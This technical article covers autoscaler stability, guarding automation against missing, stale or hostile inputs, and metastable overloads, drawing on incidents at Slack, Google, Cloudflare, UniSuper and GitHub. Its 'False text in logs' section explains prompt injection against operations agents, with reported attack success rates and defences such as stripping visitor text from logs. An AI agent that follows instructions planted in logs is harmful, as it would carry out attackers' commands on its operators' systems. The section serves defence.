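Then the waiting requests filled up the threads, and the autoscaler switched from removing servers to adding them. It tried to add 1,200 between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. The program that prepares new servers depended on the same failing network, and under this load it ran into a limit on open files and an AWS quota. Most of the new servers never became usable but still counted towards the group's maximum size, so engineers had to remove them. The engineers also turned off automatic removal. The preparation program was working again at about 8:15, and by 9:15 Slack had enough healthy servers to operate,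 though more slowly than usual.

Slack's autoscaler had made the opposite error in 2020. Web servers were waiting for a slow database, and the autoscaler treated the occupied workers as a sign of heavy demand and increased the number of servers by 75 per cent. In both incidents, the servers were waiting for something slower. Waiting lowers processor use and raises thread use, but neither measurement shows that the fault lies elsewhere. Adding web servers does not repair a database or a network, although Slack did need more servers than usual in 2021 because each request occupied a thread for longer.

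Blocking server removals whenever errors or response times are above normal is a useful precaution. Response time is a poor scaling target because it does not change in proportion to the number of servers, but it works well for deciding when to block removals. Until the fault is over, however, the service keeps servers it may not need.

### How delay causes oscillation

Even a good measurement is always slightly out of date, and a controller that reacts strongly to old information can overshoot again and again. A short equation describes this:

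e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

Here e is the error, for example the number of servers the service is short of, which is negative when it has too many. The controller acts once per step, d is the age of its information in steps, and k is the share of the measured error that it corrects each time. If k is 0.5 and the measured shortage is ten servers, the controller adds five.

Suppose the controller makes a correction of k times the error at each step. With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. If k is 1, the controller removes the error in one step. If k is between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. If k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

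Delay lowers that limit. Matsunaga (1999) states the exact condition in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, crediting it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. In the notation used here, the error decays to zero if and only if 0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, and about 0.62 with a delay of two.

The table shows how two controllers behave when both start ten servers short and act on information two steps old. One corrects 30 per cent of the error it measures, and the other corrects all of it.

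| Step | Error with k = 0.3 (stable) | Error with k = 1 (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −10 |
| 3 | 1 | −20 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −20 |
| 5 | −2.3 | −10 |
| 6 | −2.6 | 10 |
| 7 | −2.3 | 30 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 40 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 30 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.4 | −40 |
| 12 | 0.6 | −70 |

The stronger controller has the right number of servers after one step. But its delayed measurements still show ten missing, so it adds ten more, and then another ten. By the time it measures the surplus, it has twenty servers too many, and it then removes too many for the same reason. In a real service, the minimum and maximum server counts stop the swings from growing forever, and the count moves back and forth between those limits. Engineers call this flapping or thrashing.

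The Kubernetes rule corrects the whole gap at once, so k = 1. It multiplies the count instead of adding to it, but the equation is the same, apart from rounding, if e is the logarithm of the ratio of the required count to the actual count. With a delay of one step, the rule would be at the limit, and the count would swing forever.

Kubernetes avoids much of this by taking into account the copies it has already requested. In the online shop, ten copies were 90 per cent busy against a target of 60, so the autoscaler raised the total to fifteen. On its next pass, 15 seconds later, the five new copies are still starting and the first ten are as busy as before. A naive calculation, 15 × 90 ÷ 60, gives 23 copies when rounded up. When Kubernetes scales up on processor use, it counts copies that are not yet ready as using nothing, so the average is 900 ÷ 15 = 60 per cent and the total stays at fifteen.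 AWS lets operators specify how long a new server takes to warm up and makes a similar adjustment. Engineers who write a custom controller have to build in this adjustment themselves.

The other remedy is fresher data. Amazon's virtual servers publish their measurements every five minutes by default, and AWS recommends intervals of a minute or less. A controller that acted every minute on figures five minutes old would have a delay of five steps, and the limit on k would be about 0.28. With figures one minute old, it could correct more than three times as much of the error at each step and still settle. If fresher data is unavailable, the controller can act less often, so that the effect of each change shows up before the next decision, but it then responds later to a sudden surge.

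### Slowing the reaction

Most autoscalers have three further settings that prevent needless changes, and each one costs either money or spare capacity.

A tolerance band makes the controller ignore small errors. The Kubernetes default is 10 per cent, so with a target of 75 per cent processor use, nothing happens between 67.5 and 82.5 per cent. At 82 per cent, a service with 50 copies needs five more that the autoscaler won't add, and a service with 1,000 copies needs 94 more. Large services therefore have more reason to narrow the band. Kubernetes 1.33 introduced a setting for each service's band, with separate values for growing and shrinking. A narrow band for growth and a wide one for shrinking puts service to customers ahead of saving money.

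A waiting window delays removals. For each decision, Kubernetes looks back over the past five minutes and uses the highest count its formula produced in that time. Five minutes is long enough to ignore a brief dip, but too short for a service like Slack, whose traffic peaks on the hour and half-hour as scheduled messages go out. An autoscaler with a five-minute window could remove servers after each peak and add them back before the next, while a window longer than half an hour would keep them.

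Longer windows are more expensive. If a service needs 100 servers for two hours a day and 40 for the rest, following demand exactly takes 1,080 server-hours a day. A one-day window keeps all 100 servers running and takes 2,400. Many teams at Google accept that cost. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), which describes the company's internal autoscaler, reports that roughly 40 per cent of the jobs that adjust their number of copies wait two days before shrinking, and 35 per cent wait three.

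Operators can let a service grow quickly but make it shrink slowly, because a shortage of copies hurts customers immediately, while a surplus only costs money. By default, Kubernetes can double the number of copies every 15 seconds, which would take a service from 32 to 256 in three passes if the measurement were high enough. Growth at that speed can overwhelm the systems that prepare new servers, as happened at Slack. Google's autoscaler can cap the share of copies that are still starting up, which ties the speed of growth to how fast new copies become usable.

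Shrinking too slowly also causes problems, as it did at Sentry. To avoid them, operators can compare how many servers a typical burst adds with how many the controller can remove before the next burst. In the hourly example, each burst added 40 servers and the controller could remove only 32. Doubling the removal rate would let it remove up to 64, enough to return to the starting size each time.

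By default, the Kubernetes autoscaler can remove every copy of a service above the minimum in a single step once the five-minute window has passed. If a measurement stays falsely low for longer than that, a service with 200 copies and a minimum of ten could lose 190 of them at once. Capping removals at 10 per cent a minute, which Kubernetes gives as an example setting, would leave about 118 copies after five minutes and give engineers time to step in.

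### What automatic sizing gained at Google

Autopilot is good historical evidence that a well-tuned controller can do better than people at this work. When the paper appeared in 2020, Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for more than 48 per cent of resource use across Google's machines. It sets the number of copies of a job and how much memory and processor time each copy can use, though the published results mostly concern memory. Google's cluster software may kill a program that exceeds its memory limit, so engineers who set limits by hand tend to ask for far too much.

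The more advanced version of Autopilot considers every possible limit and adds up three penalties for each: one for how often recent use went above the limit, one for how often it stayed below, and a fixed one if the limit differs from the current one. It chooses the limit with the lowest total and adds a safety margin. The fixed penalty works like a tolerance band, because Autopilot changes the limit only if doing so reduces the other two penalties by more than that amount. In about 70 per cent of the daily records, Autopilot did not change a job's limit.

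In a sample of 20,000 jobs, those with this version of Autopilot left an average of 23 per cent of their reserved memory unused. For jobs with manual limits, the figure was 60 per cent if the limits were hard and 46 per cent if they were soft, meaning that a job could exceed them while the machine had memory to spare. Jobs were also more reliable under Autopilot. By one of the paper's definitions, memory kills seriously affected a job on 98 job-days, compared with 807 under hard manual limits and 994 under soft ones.

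These groups might have differed for other reasons, because nobody assigned the jobs at random. For example, teams whose memory use was erratic may have kept manual limits for that reason. Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 jobs through a switch to Autopilot. The memory these jobs wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of job-days with at least one memory kill fell from 348 to 48. This comparison is more convincing, but it includes only jobs that switched successfully. Nearly all of them also moved from hard to soft limits at the same time, which by itself could prevent some kills.

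Autopilot also depended on how Google builds its software. Under the advanced version, each copy was killed about 0.013 times per day, compared with 0.002 under a simpler version that left more memory unused. Google accepted this because most of its services run many copies and can lose one without customers noticing. A company that runs its database as a single copy would need a much larger safety margin and would save less.

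Some services did better with their own measurements. The load on Google's file servers, for example, rises almost linearly with the total size of the files they manage, so total file size predicts their needs better than past processor and memory use. Google let teams supply their own formulas while Autopilot carried out the changes, and within three months those formulas managed 13 per cent of the company's computing resources.

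## Guarding against missing, stale and hostile inputs

A controller can measure the right thing and still receive a wrong value. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied the reports on every major outage in a large cloud provider's wide-area network over five years. The most common root cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was incorrect input to the central program that chooses traffic routes. In one case, the program chose the best possible routes for the network map it received, but the map left out about a third of the network's capacity.

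### When an empty list means everything

Google's automation once sent the machines in all its small server installations worldwide to have their disks erased because a lookup returned an empty response, according to *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering. During a routine test, the automation that retires old installations received two requests in a row for the same one. On the second request, it looked up the machines in the rack, got an empty response, and passed that response to the machine database as a filter. A machine matches a filter if it meets all the filter's conditions, so a filter with no conditions matches every machine.

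Alarms soon went off around the world. Engineers disabled all the team's automation and, within an hour, moved the traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently. Users may have noticed slower responses, but their requests still succeeded. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days, and the last machines took another month or two.

A filter that isn't empty can also match too much. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google script that sent retired network switches to be decommissioned. After the underlying data changed, the script matched every load balancer of one type. By luck, the load balancers kept carrying traffic even though Google's records listed them as decommissioned.

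A program that deletes things should therefore stop if its list is empty or the lookup fails. Anyone who wants to select everything should have to say so explicitly. The request should also include the expected number of objects, so that the program can compare it with the number matched, a check that would catch both of Google's mistakes. If a rack holds 40 machines and the filter matches several thousand, the program can refuse before it erases anything.

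Confusing "no data" with zero also distorts ordinary scaling. Suppose ten copies of a program have a target of 60 per cent processor use. Eight report 30 per cent and two report nothing. If the autoscaler counts the two missing copies as idle, the average is 24 per cent and it cuts the total to four copies. If it counts them as fully busy, the average is 44 per cent and it keeps eight. It is safer to count copies that report nothing as busy when considering removals and as idle when considering additions, as Kubernetes does.

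### A blank field that became a deletion date

In May 2024, the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost a private cloud because Google operators had left a field blank when they set it up with an internal tool in early 2023. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled the blank with a fixed one-year term, a default that Google says was unknown at the time. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

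UniSuper received no warning, because Google's system sent notices only before deletions that customers had requested. The fund's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The recovery relied on third-party backup software and on backups that survived in Google's storage service in the same region.

Google Cloud says its operators followed internal procedures, so telling them to be more careful would have done little to prevent a repeat. The tool should have rejected the blank field or used the least harmful default, which here was no expiry date. Engineers can test each optional field by leaving it empty and tracing the effects, including those a year later. Google has since retired the tool, corrected the deletion behaviour and checked its other private clouds for the same problem.

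Two further checks would have helped, however the deletion date was set. A notice before every deletion, whether a person or a system requested it, would have given UniSuper time to object. The system could also have checked for recent activity, since an environment that the fund's members are using is clearly not ready for deletion.

### Putting an age limit on readings

An old reading is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks normal. Each reading should carry the time it was taken, and the controller should discard any reading older than a set limit. Arrival time is not enough, because a backed-up queue can deliver an hour-old reading that appears new.

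The right limit on the age of readings depends on how fast conditions can change. Suppose a service has 20 per cent more capacity than its current load requires, and traffic can grow by 5 per cent a minute. Load would reach capacity in about 3 minutes 45 seconds. If a new server takes two minutes to start, the autoscaler needs readings no more than about 1 minute 45 seconds old.

Readings often go missing during the faults when they would be most useful. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that when a Google Cloud outage disrupted GitLab, its metrics became patchy because it stored them in Google Cloud Storage. A controller that must keep working during a provider's outage needs at least its most recent readings stored outside that provider.

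### A file too large to read

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, regenerates a file for its bot detection every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. The file lists features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request came from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a permissions change made a second set of tables visible to the database query that builds the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The query did not specify which database to use, so it returned duplicate features.

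Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests between visitors and websites, had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but that would give only about 120 features, so it must have contained more duplicates than that. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the proxy crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors, because the missing scores looked like very low ones.

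At first, only part of the database cluster had the new permissions, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran. The network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Engineers stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier version of the file had restored most traffic.

The newer proxy detected that the bad file exceeded the 200-feature limit, but it could only respond by crashing. A safer program would check the number of features, look for duplicates and, if the file failed either check, keep using the last one that passed. Bot detection would have relied on a file a few hours old, but the websites would have stayed up. Cloudflare has since said it will check the files it generates itself as strictly as it checks files from users.

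### Checking one signal against another

Limits on plausible values catch only inputs that look wrong. The network that Krentsel and colleagues studied already had checks for an empty map and for empty regions. A faulty update produced the incomplete map by making regional programs send their maps before all routers had reported. Every region still had some capacity, so the map passed. A stricter limit might have stopped that map, but it might also reject an accurate map after a disaster disabled many routers at once.

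CrossCheck instead compares the input with readings from the routers. The bytes that leave one router on a link should match the bytes that arrive at the next. If the input shows heavy traffic from Paris to Tokyo, that traffic should appear in the counters of every router on the way. A wrong input conflicts with readings along whole paths, which distinguishes it from a faulty counter that disagrees only with the readings around it. CrossCheck first corrects the isolated errors, then tests the input against the corrected readings. It decides whether a link is working by a majority vote of five signals.

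CrossCheck ran alongside the provider's live network for four weeks but could not affect it. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known case of bad input, which the existing checks missed. In that case, a bug doubled every traffic estimate in a copy of the database for most of three days. In simulations, CrossCheck detected every error that removed at least 5 per cent of demand and 74 per cent of those that removed 2 to 3 per cent. It also raised no false alarms in simulations where 30 per cent of the counters wrongly read zero.

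False alarms matter because the check runs so often. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three a day, and operators would soon ignore them. The results are promising, but they include only one real incident, and the simulated errors were accidental rather than malicious.

Independent signals are even more valuable before an irreversible action. Google describes automation that assumed a machine stored nothing if its first disk was unused. A year earlier, engineers had deliberately left that disk unused on a large database cluster to make the cluster faster. The automation wiped all the cluster's data, and only copies elsewhere prevented a permanent loss. A second signal, such as recent reads and writes on the other disks, would have contradicted the first.

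Suppose each signal wrongly marks one working machine in a thousand as safe to erase, and a company checks 10,000 working machines a year. With one signal, it erases ten a year by mistake. Requiring two independent signals reduces that to one a century. The benefit disappears if both signals come from the same inventory database, because one wrong entry then corrupts both. The check should also run immediately before the erasure, in case another program has put the machine back to work.

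### What to do while the input is bad

A correct reading can also trigger the wrong response. On 7 May 2026, GitHub was running a large database migration as part of its recovery from an earlier incident. Several replicas, or copies of the database, fell behind. None served users, but a safeguard responded to the lag by slowing all writes to that group of databases. This delayed the background work that triggers GitHub's AI agents. For about two hours, no new coding-agent sessions started from pull requests (proposed code changes), and code-review sessions fell by about half.

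GitHub maintains that the safeguard responded correctly. That is defensible, since a replica that serves no traffic may later have to take over, and if it had fallen behind it would lack recent data. But slowing all writes also held up work that users were waiting for. A better safeguard would slow the migration first and protect urgent writes for as long as possible. GitHub is changing its critical background processing so that essential events are still processed during replication lag.

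Every controller needs a planned response to bad input, and the best choice depends on which mistake costs less.

| Controller | Response while its input is missing or implausible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | Keep all current servers and allow additions up to the maximum | Some servers sit idle |
| Database failover | Stay on the main database until a second observer confirms that it has failed | A real failure lasts longer |
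| Machine retirement | Stop and alert an engineer | Old machines pile up |
| Configuration distribution | Keep the last version that passed its checks | Settings go out of date |
| Bot detection | Mark requests as unscored and let them through | More bots reach the site |

Keeping the last decision works only for a while. A service running 40 servers when it loses its measurements at 3 a.m. may need 100 by 9 a.m. One solution is to fall back on the number of servers it needed at the same hour a week earlier.

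### Traffic meant to waste money

Attackers can manipulate an autoscaler without falsifying any reading, because anyone who can send requests can create load. *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes economic denial of sustainability, in which hostile traffic makes a service expand until the bill becomes a burden. A related attack, denial of wallet, targets serverless platforms, where the provider runs short pieces of code on demand and charges for each run. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) explains that these attacks can run up costs without disrupting availability. An alarm that tracks only outages may therefore miss them.

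The autoscaler's maximum also limits the bill. Suppose a service normally runs 32 copies, has a maximum of 256, and each copy costs 20 cents an hour. An attack that keeps the service at its maximum costs an extra $44.80 an hour, or $2,688 from Friday at 8 p.m. to Monday at 8 a.m. Lowering the maximum reduces that loss but lets hostile traffic crowd out customers sooner. Operators should therefore limit each client's requests before they reach the autoscaled service, and set an alarm on spending per completed order or other unit of useful work.

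In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) tested how far faults and hostile traffic could distort scaling decisions. Park ran a web application on six virtual machines, disrupted three of them for five minutes, and fed the readings into simulated autoscalers. When the autoscalers had a target of 85 per cent use, a flood of web requests made them overestimate the machine size needed by more than 140 per cent in the worst cases. A disk fault had a similar effect. A router fault made them underestimate it by up to 16.7 per cent, because programs waiting for the network used less processor time, as happened at Slack in 2021. With a target of 50 per cent, the overestimates from floods and disk faults fell to around 20 per cent.

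These figures show what can happen rather than what usually happens, because Park chose attacks strong enough to make wrong decisions likely. The simulated autoscalers also used the highest reading in a 15-minute window, so a single spike could determine the result. Using an average or a percentile reduces the effect of a brief burst but also delays the response to a real surge.

### False text in logs

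Operations agents are also vulnerable because they read text that outsiders can write. When a request to a website fails, the log often includes the address the visitor requested and whatever they typed. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in that text as if it came from an operator, an attack known as prompt injection. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that the false text in logs is part of the evidence the model is supposed to analyse, so the agent cannot avoid reading it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends that designers assume attackers can get their exact words into logs.

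These attacks have often succeeded in experiments. In *LogJack* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B carried out planted commands word for word in 86.2 per cent of active-mode trials. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues steered operations agents through false telemetry (the measurements and logs a system produces) with an average success rate of 90 per cent. The attacks also evaded three prompt-injection detection tools. Those agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models may well resist better. But attackers can keep trying, and an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

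The most promising defence removes untrusted text before the model reads it. A log record has a known structure, so software can keep the time, the service name and the error code, and replace the visitor's text with a neutral label. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of cleaning blocked attacks through telemetry without hurting the agents' normal performance. The cleaning could still hide a useful clue if the visitor's text caused the fault, as when an unusual web address crashes a program. An engineer can look at the original record in those cases.

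Attackers can also falsify metrics. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker can distort those rates by submitting false failure reports. The paper suggests comparing the events clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the failures. Operators should also audit changes to the definition of success. The same checks can catch ordinary bugs.

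Besides logs, agents rely on tickets, repair instructions and engineers' notes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that these may be outdated, incomplete or malicious. Tests that supply only clean, reliable descriptions probably overstate how safely an agent can work alone, so operators should include some wrong tickets and old instructions in their tests before allowing unattended repairs.

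An agent's conclusion should also be supported by a source that outsiders cannot write to. Suppose an outsider writes in a log that a new release corrupted data and recommends a rollback. A separate program can check the deployment record and block the rollback if there has been no new release. If false text gets past that check too, the agent's permissions still limit what it can change.

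## Finding overloads that sustain themselves

A service can stay overloaded for hours after the original cause is gone because it spends its capacity on work that no longer helps anyone. This can happen even when its measurements are accurate and its controllers are working as designed. Engineers often have to restart the service or turn customers away before it recovers.

### Why an overload outlasts its cause

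*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) defined the terms that engineers now use. A metastable failure is an overload that a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps going after the trigger is gone. The trigger is the event that starts the overload, such as a burst of traffic or a failed server. A system is in a vulnerable state if it handles its normal load well but a large enough trigger could cause a metastable failure.

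Retries are the most common effect that sustains an overload. Suppose the online shop's checkout service can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 700. If a request gets no answer within two seconds, the customer's app abandons it and sends it again, up to twice. Then the service's database stalls for 30 seconds, and requests pile up in a queue.

When the database recovers, each request still waits in the queue for more than two seconds. The service completes 1,000 requests a second, but the app has stopped waiting by the time each one finishes. Every request therefore fails three times, so the 700 requests a second become 2,100 and the queue keeps growing even though the database is working again.

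If nothing else changes, the overload lasts until customers send fewer than about 333 requests a second, because three times 333 is just under 1,000. With a capacity of 2,400, the service would recover from the same stall without help, because it could handle all 2,100 attempts and still work through the queue.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the general rule:

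stable threshold = normal capacity ÷ maximum amplification

Amplification is the factor by which a failure multiplies the work, here three. A failure that also reduces capacity lowers the threshold further. If the checkout service could do only half its normal work while overloaded, the threshold would fall to about 167. A system recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below the threshold, but it may not recover if the load is above it.

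The threshold describes the worst case, in which all the work is wasted. If apps were still waiting for the 1,000 answers the service produces each second, the service would soon catch up with 700 customers. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* distinguishes throughput, the work a system completes, from goodput, the part of that work that is still useful. In the example, throughput is at its maximum and goodput is close to zero. An alarm on completed requests would not go off, so operators should count the answers that arrive in time.

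Bronson and colleagues consider the root cause to be the sustaining effect rather than the trigger. Preventing another database stall would remove one trigger, but a faulty release or a busy sale could start the same loop. Brooker, who works at AWS, calls this point uncontroversial but important. Reducing triggers still makes failures rarer, though nobody can list them all in advance.

### How saving capacity makes a system vulnerable

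Suppose the shop had a capacity of 2,400 requests a second and no retries, and one request in a hundred failed at random. The app's developers added two retries, which cut the failures that customers saw to about one in a million. Later an allocator, a controller that decides how much capacity each service gets, measured the servers as 71 per cent idle. It cut capacity to 1,000 requests a second, which reduced the bill by 58 per cent.

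| Capacity | Retries | Stable threshold | State at 700 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | None | 2,400 | Stable |
| 2,400 | Two | 800 | Stable |
| 1,000 | None | 1,000 | Stable |
| 1,000 | Two | 333 | Vulnerable |

Either change would have been safe alone, but together they leave the service at more than twice its stable threshold. Meanwhile, its error rate, cost and server use all look better than before. Response times may be slightly longer, but probably not enough to worry anyone. Brooker warns that a team reviewing its error rate every week can make its system worse this way by adding retries.

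When several components retry, their attempts multiply. If the app and a gateway between it and the service each make up to three attempts, one customer request can become nine requests to the service, and the threshold drops to 111.

Caches, which keep copies of frequently used data, carry a similar risk. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90 per cent of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times its capacity. Requests then time out before the application can put their results into the cache, so the cache stays empty.

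An allocator whose decisions are based only on load and cost will remove the capacity needed for recovery. Operators can prevent this by setting a minimum capacity equal to peak load times maximum amplification, which is 2,100 for the shop. Any change to a retry setting should trigger a recalculation of this minimum.

### What Huang and colleagues found in past outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They also describe one from inside Twitter, bringing the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. They count at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade among these failures. AWS's server-lease manager collapsed in a similar way in October 2025.

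About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration or code, and about 35 per cent were load spikes. Many incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained over half of the failures. In over 55 per cent of the incidents, engineers used load shedding, deliberately refusing some work so that the rest could be completed. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

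These counts don't measure how common metastable failures are, because companies mostly publish reports about severe outages. Many reports also left out details, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Retries may feature so prominently partly because a retry storm is easy to recognise in a written account.

At Twitter, the sustaining effect was garbage collection, the process by which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A load test lengthened the queue of requests. The waiting requests filled memory, garbage collection took more processor time, and the service slowed down, which lengthened the queue further. Even after operators returned the load to its pre-test level, the success rate stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service.

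Small differences can decide whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a MongoDB database on three servers with about 6,200 requests a second, a three-second timeout and up to four retries. They then briefly cut the main server's processor capacity:

| Cut in processor capacity | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 per cent | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80 per cent | 10 seconds | Normal | Did not recover |
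| 80 per cent | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80 per cent | 10 seconds | About 30 per cent lower | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell to about 600. A team that had tested only the 78 per cent cut might have concluded that its database was safe.

The third run recovered because the trigger ended a second earlier, before retries had built up too far. In the shop's case, removing the trigger is enough only while retries add no more than 43 per cent to the load of 700. An automatic repair that acts within seconds can therefore prevent an outage that a person responding ten minutes later could not.

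Repairs can also strengthen the loop. After a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database, engineers blamed the slow recovery on servers that had stopped retrying, and decided that servers should keep retrying. About a year later, servers that kept retrying prolonged a similar outage of DynamoDB, another Amazon database. Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests after one incident, and in the next incident the extra logging increased the work each retry required.

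### GitHub's outages of 6 and 26 August 2026

On 6 August, a routine deployment started an outage of GitHub Actions that lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic moved to the other sites and overloaded them. The sidecars that carried the network traffic ran short of processor time and memory, and errors spread to other clusters. GitHub rolled back the new code, which confirmed that the code was not at fault.

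When a service replaces a tenth of its copies at a time, the other nine tenths have to handle all its traffic. If the copies normally run at 92 per cent of capacity, the remaining ones would need to run at 102 per cent. Starting new copies before stopping old ones avoids this but requires extra machines during each deployment. GitHub plans to avoid reducing capacity during deployments and to add headroom and autoscaling to the affected services.

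Engineers spent roughly two hours adding capacity and slowing incoming work. The core services began to recover, but a large backlog remained. An old bug was sending jobs that GitHub had already revoked to runners, the machines that carry out customers' jobs. The runners got stuck retrying those jobs instead of starting valid ones. GitHub describes this as a "self-amplifying backlog". Engineers had to fix the bug, drain the queues and raise internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery.

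The later hours fit the definition of a metastable failure well, though GitHub does not use the term. The deployment had ended and rolling it back had not helped, while the runners' retries kept useful work waiting. The bug would have done little harm on an ordinary day, when the queue holds few revoked jobs.

The outage on 26 August lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database that Actions depends on was already close to its limit. Queries slowed, the main database server became saturated, and the service that assigns jobs to runners fell behind. Engineers switched to a replica, but this helped only partly, presumably because the replica received the same load.

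They then throttled incoming events, but at first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database. Once it had recovered, they raised the limits by hand in small steps to avoid overloading it again. GitHub had no circuit breaker to cut the load automatically at the first signs of stress, and is now adding one. It also plans to restrict how often the service falls back to the main database when a replica lags, since this adds load to a server that may already be overloaded.

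It is less clear that this outage was metastable. GitHub does not say what would have happened if engineers had just waited for the burst to pass, and a database near its limit can take a long time to clear a backlog even without a feedback loop.

### When the controller is part of the loop

A controller can sustain a failure even when the main symptom is not a growing queue. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent it a short signal called a heartbeat. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

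Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed too, so it put them to sleep and ordered replacements. The servers went to sleep almost at once, but the replacements took longer to wake, which left even fewer servers to share the load, and more of them missed heartbeats. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

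The researchers propose delaying the sleep command for longer than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 120 seconds and the timeout is 30, the manager should wait more than 150 seconds. This keeps the old server working until the replacements are running. The drawback is that a server that really is faulty also stays in service for more than two and a half minutes.

They proved that this design recovers, but the proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, whereas a real backlog would take time to clear. They also tested a short model of the system rather than the platform's own software.

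Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise earlier work for describing the symptoms of metastable failures instead of their causes. They look for cycles of components in which each one, while trying to stabilise itself, can disturb the next. To find these cycles, engineers can draw an arrow from each component to every component it affects, then mark the arrows where the effect could make the second component's condition worse. A loop of marked arrows is a warning, though the system may never fail. If there is no such loop, their theorem rules out a metastable failure, provided the real system meets the model's assumptions.

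This method can find problems that the threshold formula misses, including the swinging server count. But it works only if the drawing is complete, and the harmful arrow in the gaming incident came from busy servers sending heartbeats late, a detail that is easy to leave out. The formula is cruder but takes a few minutes to apply, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Predicting a collapse before it happens

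Load tests rarely find these failures by chance, because there are too many combinations of load, timeout, queue length and retry settings to try. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, narrow the search in four steps:

- A queueing model calculates how the number of waiting requests and the number of pending retries are likely to change. It takes seconds, so engineers can try thousands of settings.
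- A simulation follows individual requests through the most worrying settings, which takes minutes.
- An emulation runs on real servers with real networking software, but each request only waits for a set time instead of doing any work. This takes hours.
- A stress test of the actual service confirms whether the predicted failure occurs.

Their example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to five. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the limit was 35.

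A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as clients wait, so the server works on requests that clients have abandoned. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before clients give up. The server was only half busy before the burst in both cases, so low average use does not guarantee safety.

The checkout service could apply the same idea by limiting its queue to fewer than 2,000 requests, which is two seconds of work. The shop loses little by refusing requests beyond that limit, since they would time out anyway. But if the servers slow down, even a queue within the limit could take too long to clear. Discarding any request that has waited more than two seconds works however fast the service is running.

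The researchers, most of whom work at AWS, already use this method to advise the company's service teams, but it is unfinished. Retries made up a 20 per cent larger share of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers did not yet know why. The queueing model also becomes less accurate as amplification grows. They accept that its predictions have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

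### Breaking the loop, and what each method costs

A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of all requests, such as the 10 per cent given as an example in conference slides published by USENIX (2018). At that limit, the shop's 700 requests could grow to at most 778, well within its capacity of 1,000. Without a budget, it would need capacity for 2,100.

During small faults, a retry budget leaves some customers with errors that a retry might have prevented. If 30 per cent of first attempts fail for a few seconds, that is 210 failures a second. The budget allows only about 78 retries a second, so about 132 customers a second get an error without a retry. A budget also works only in software that the operator controls, since outside developers can write programs that retry without limit.

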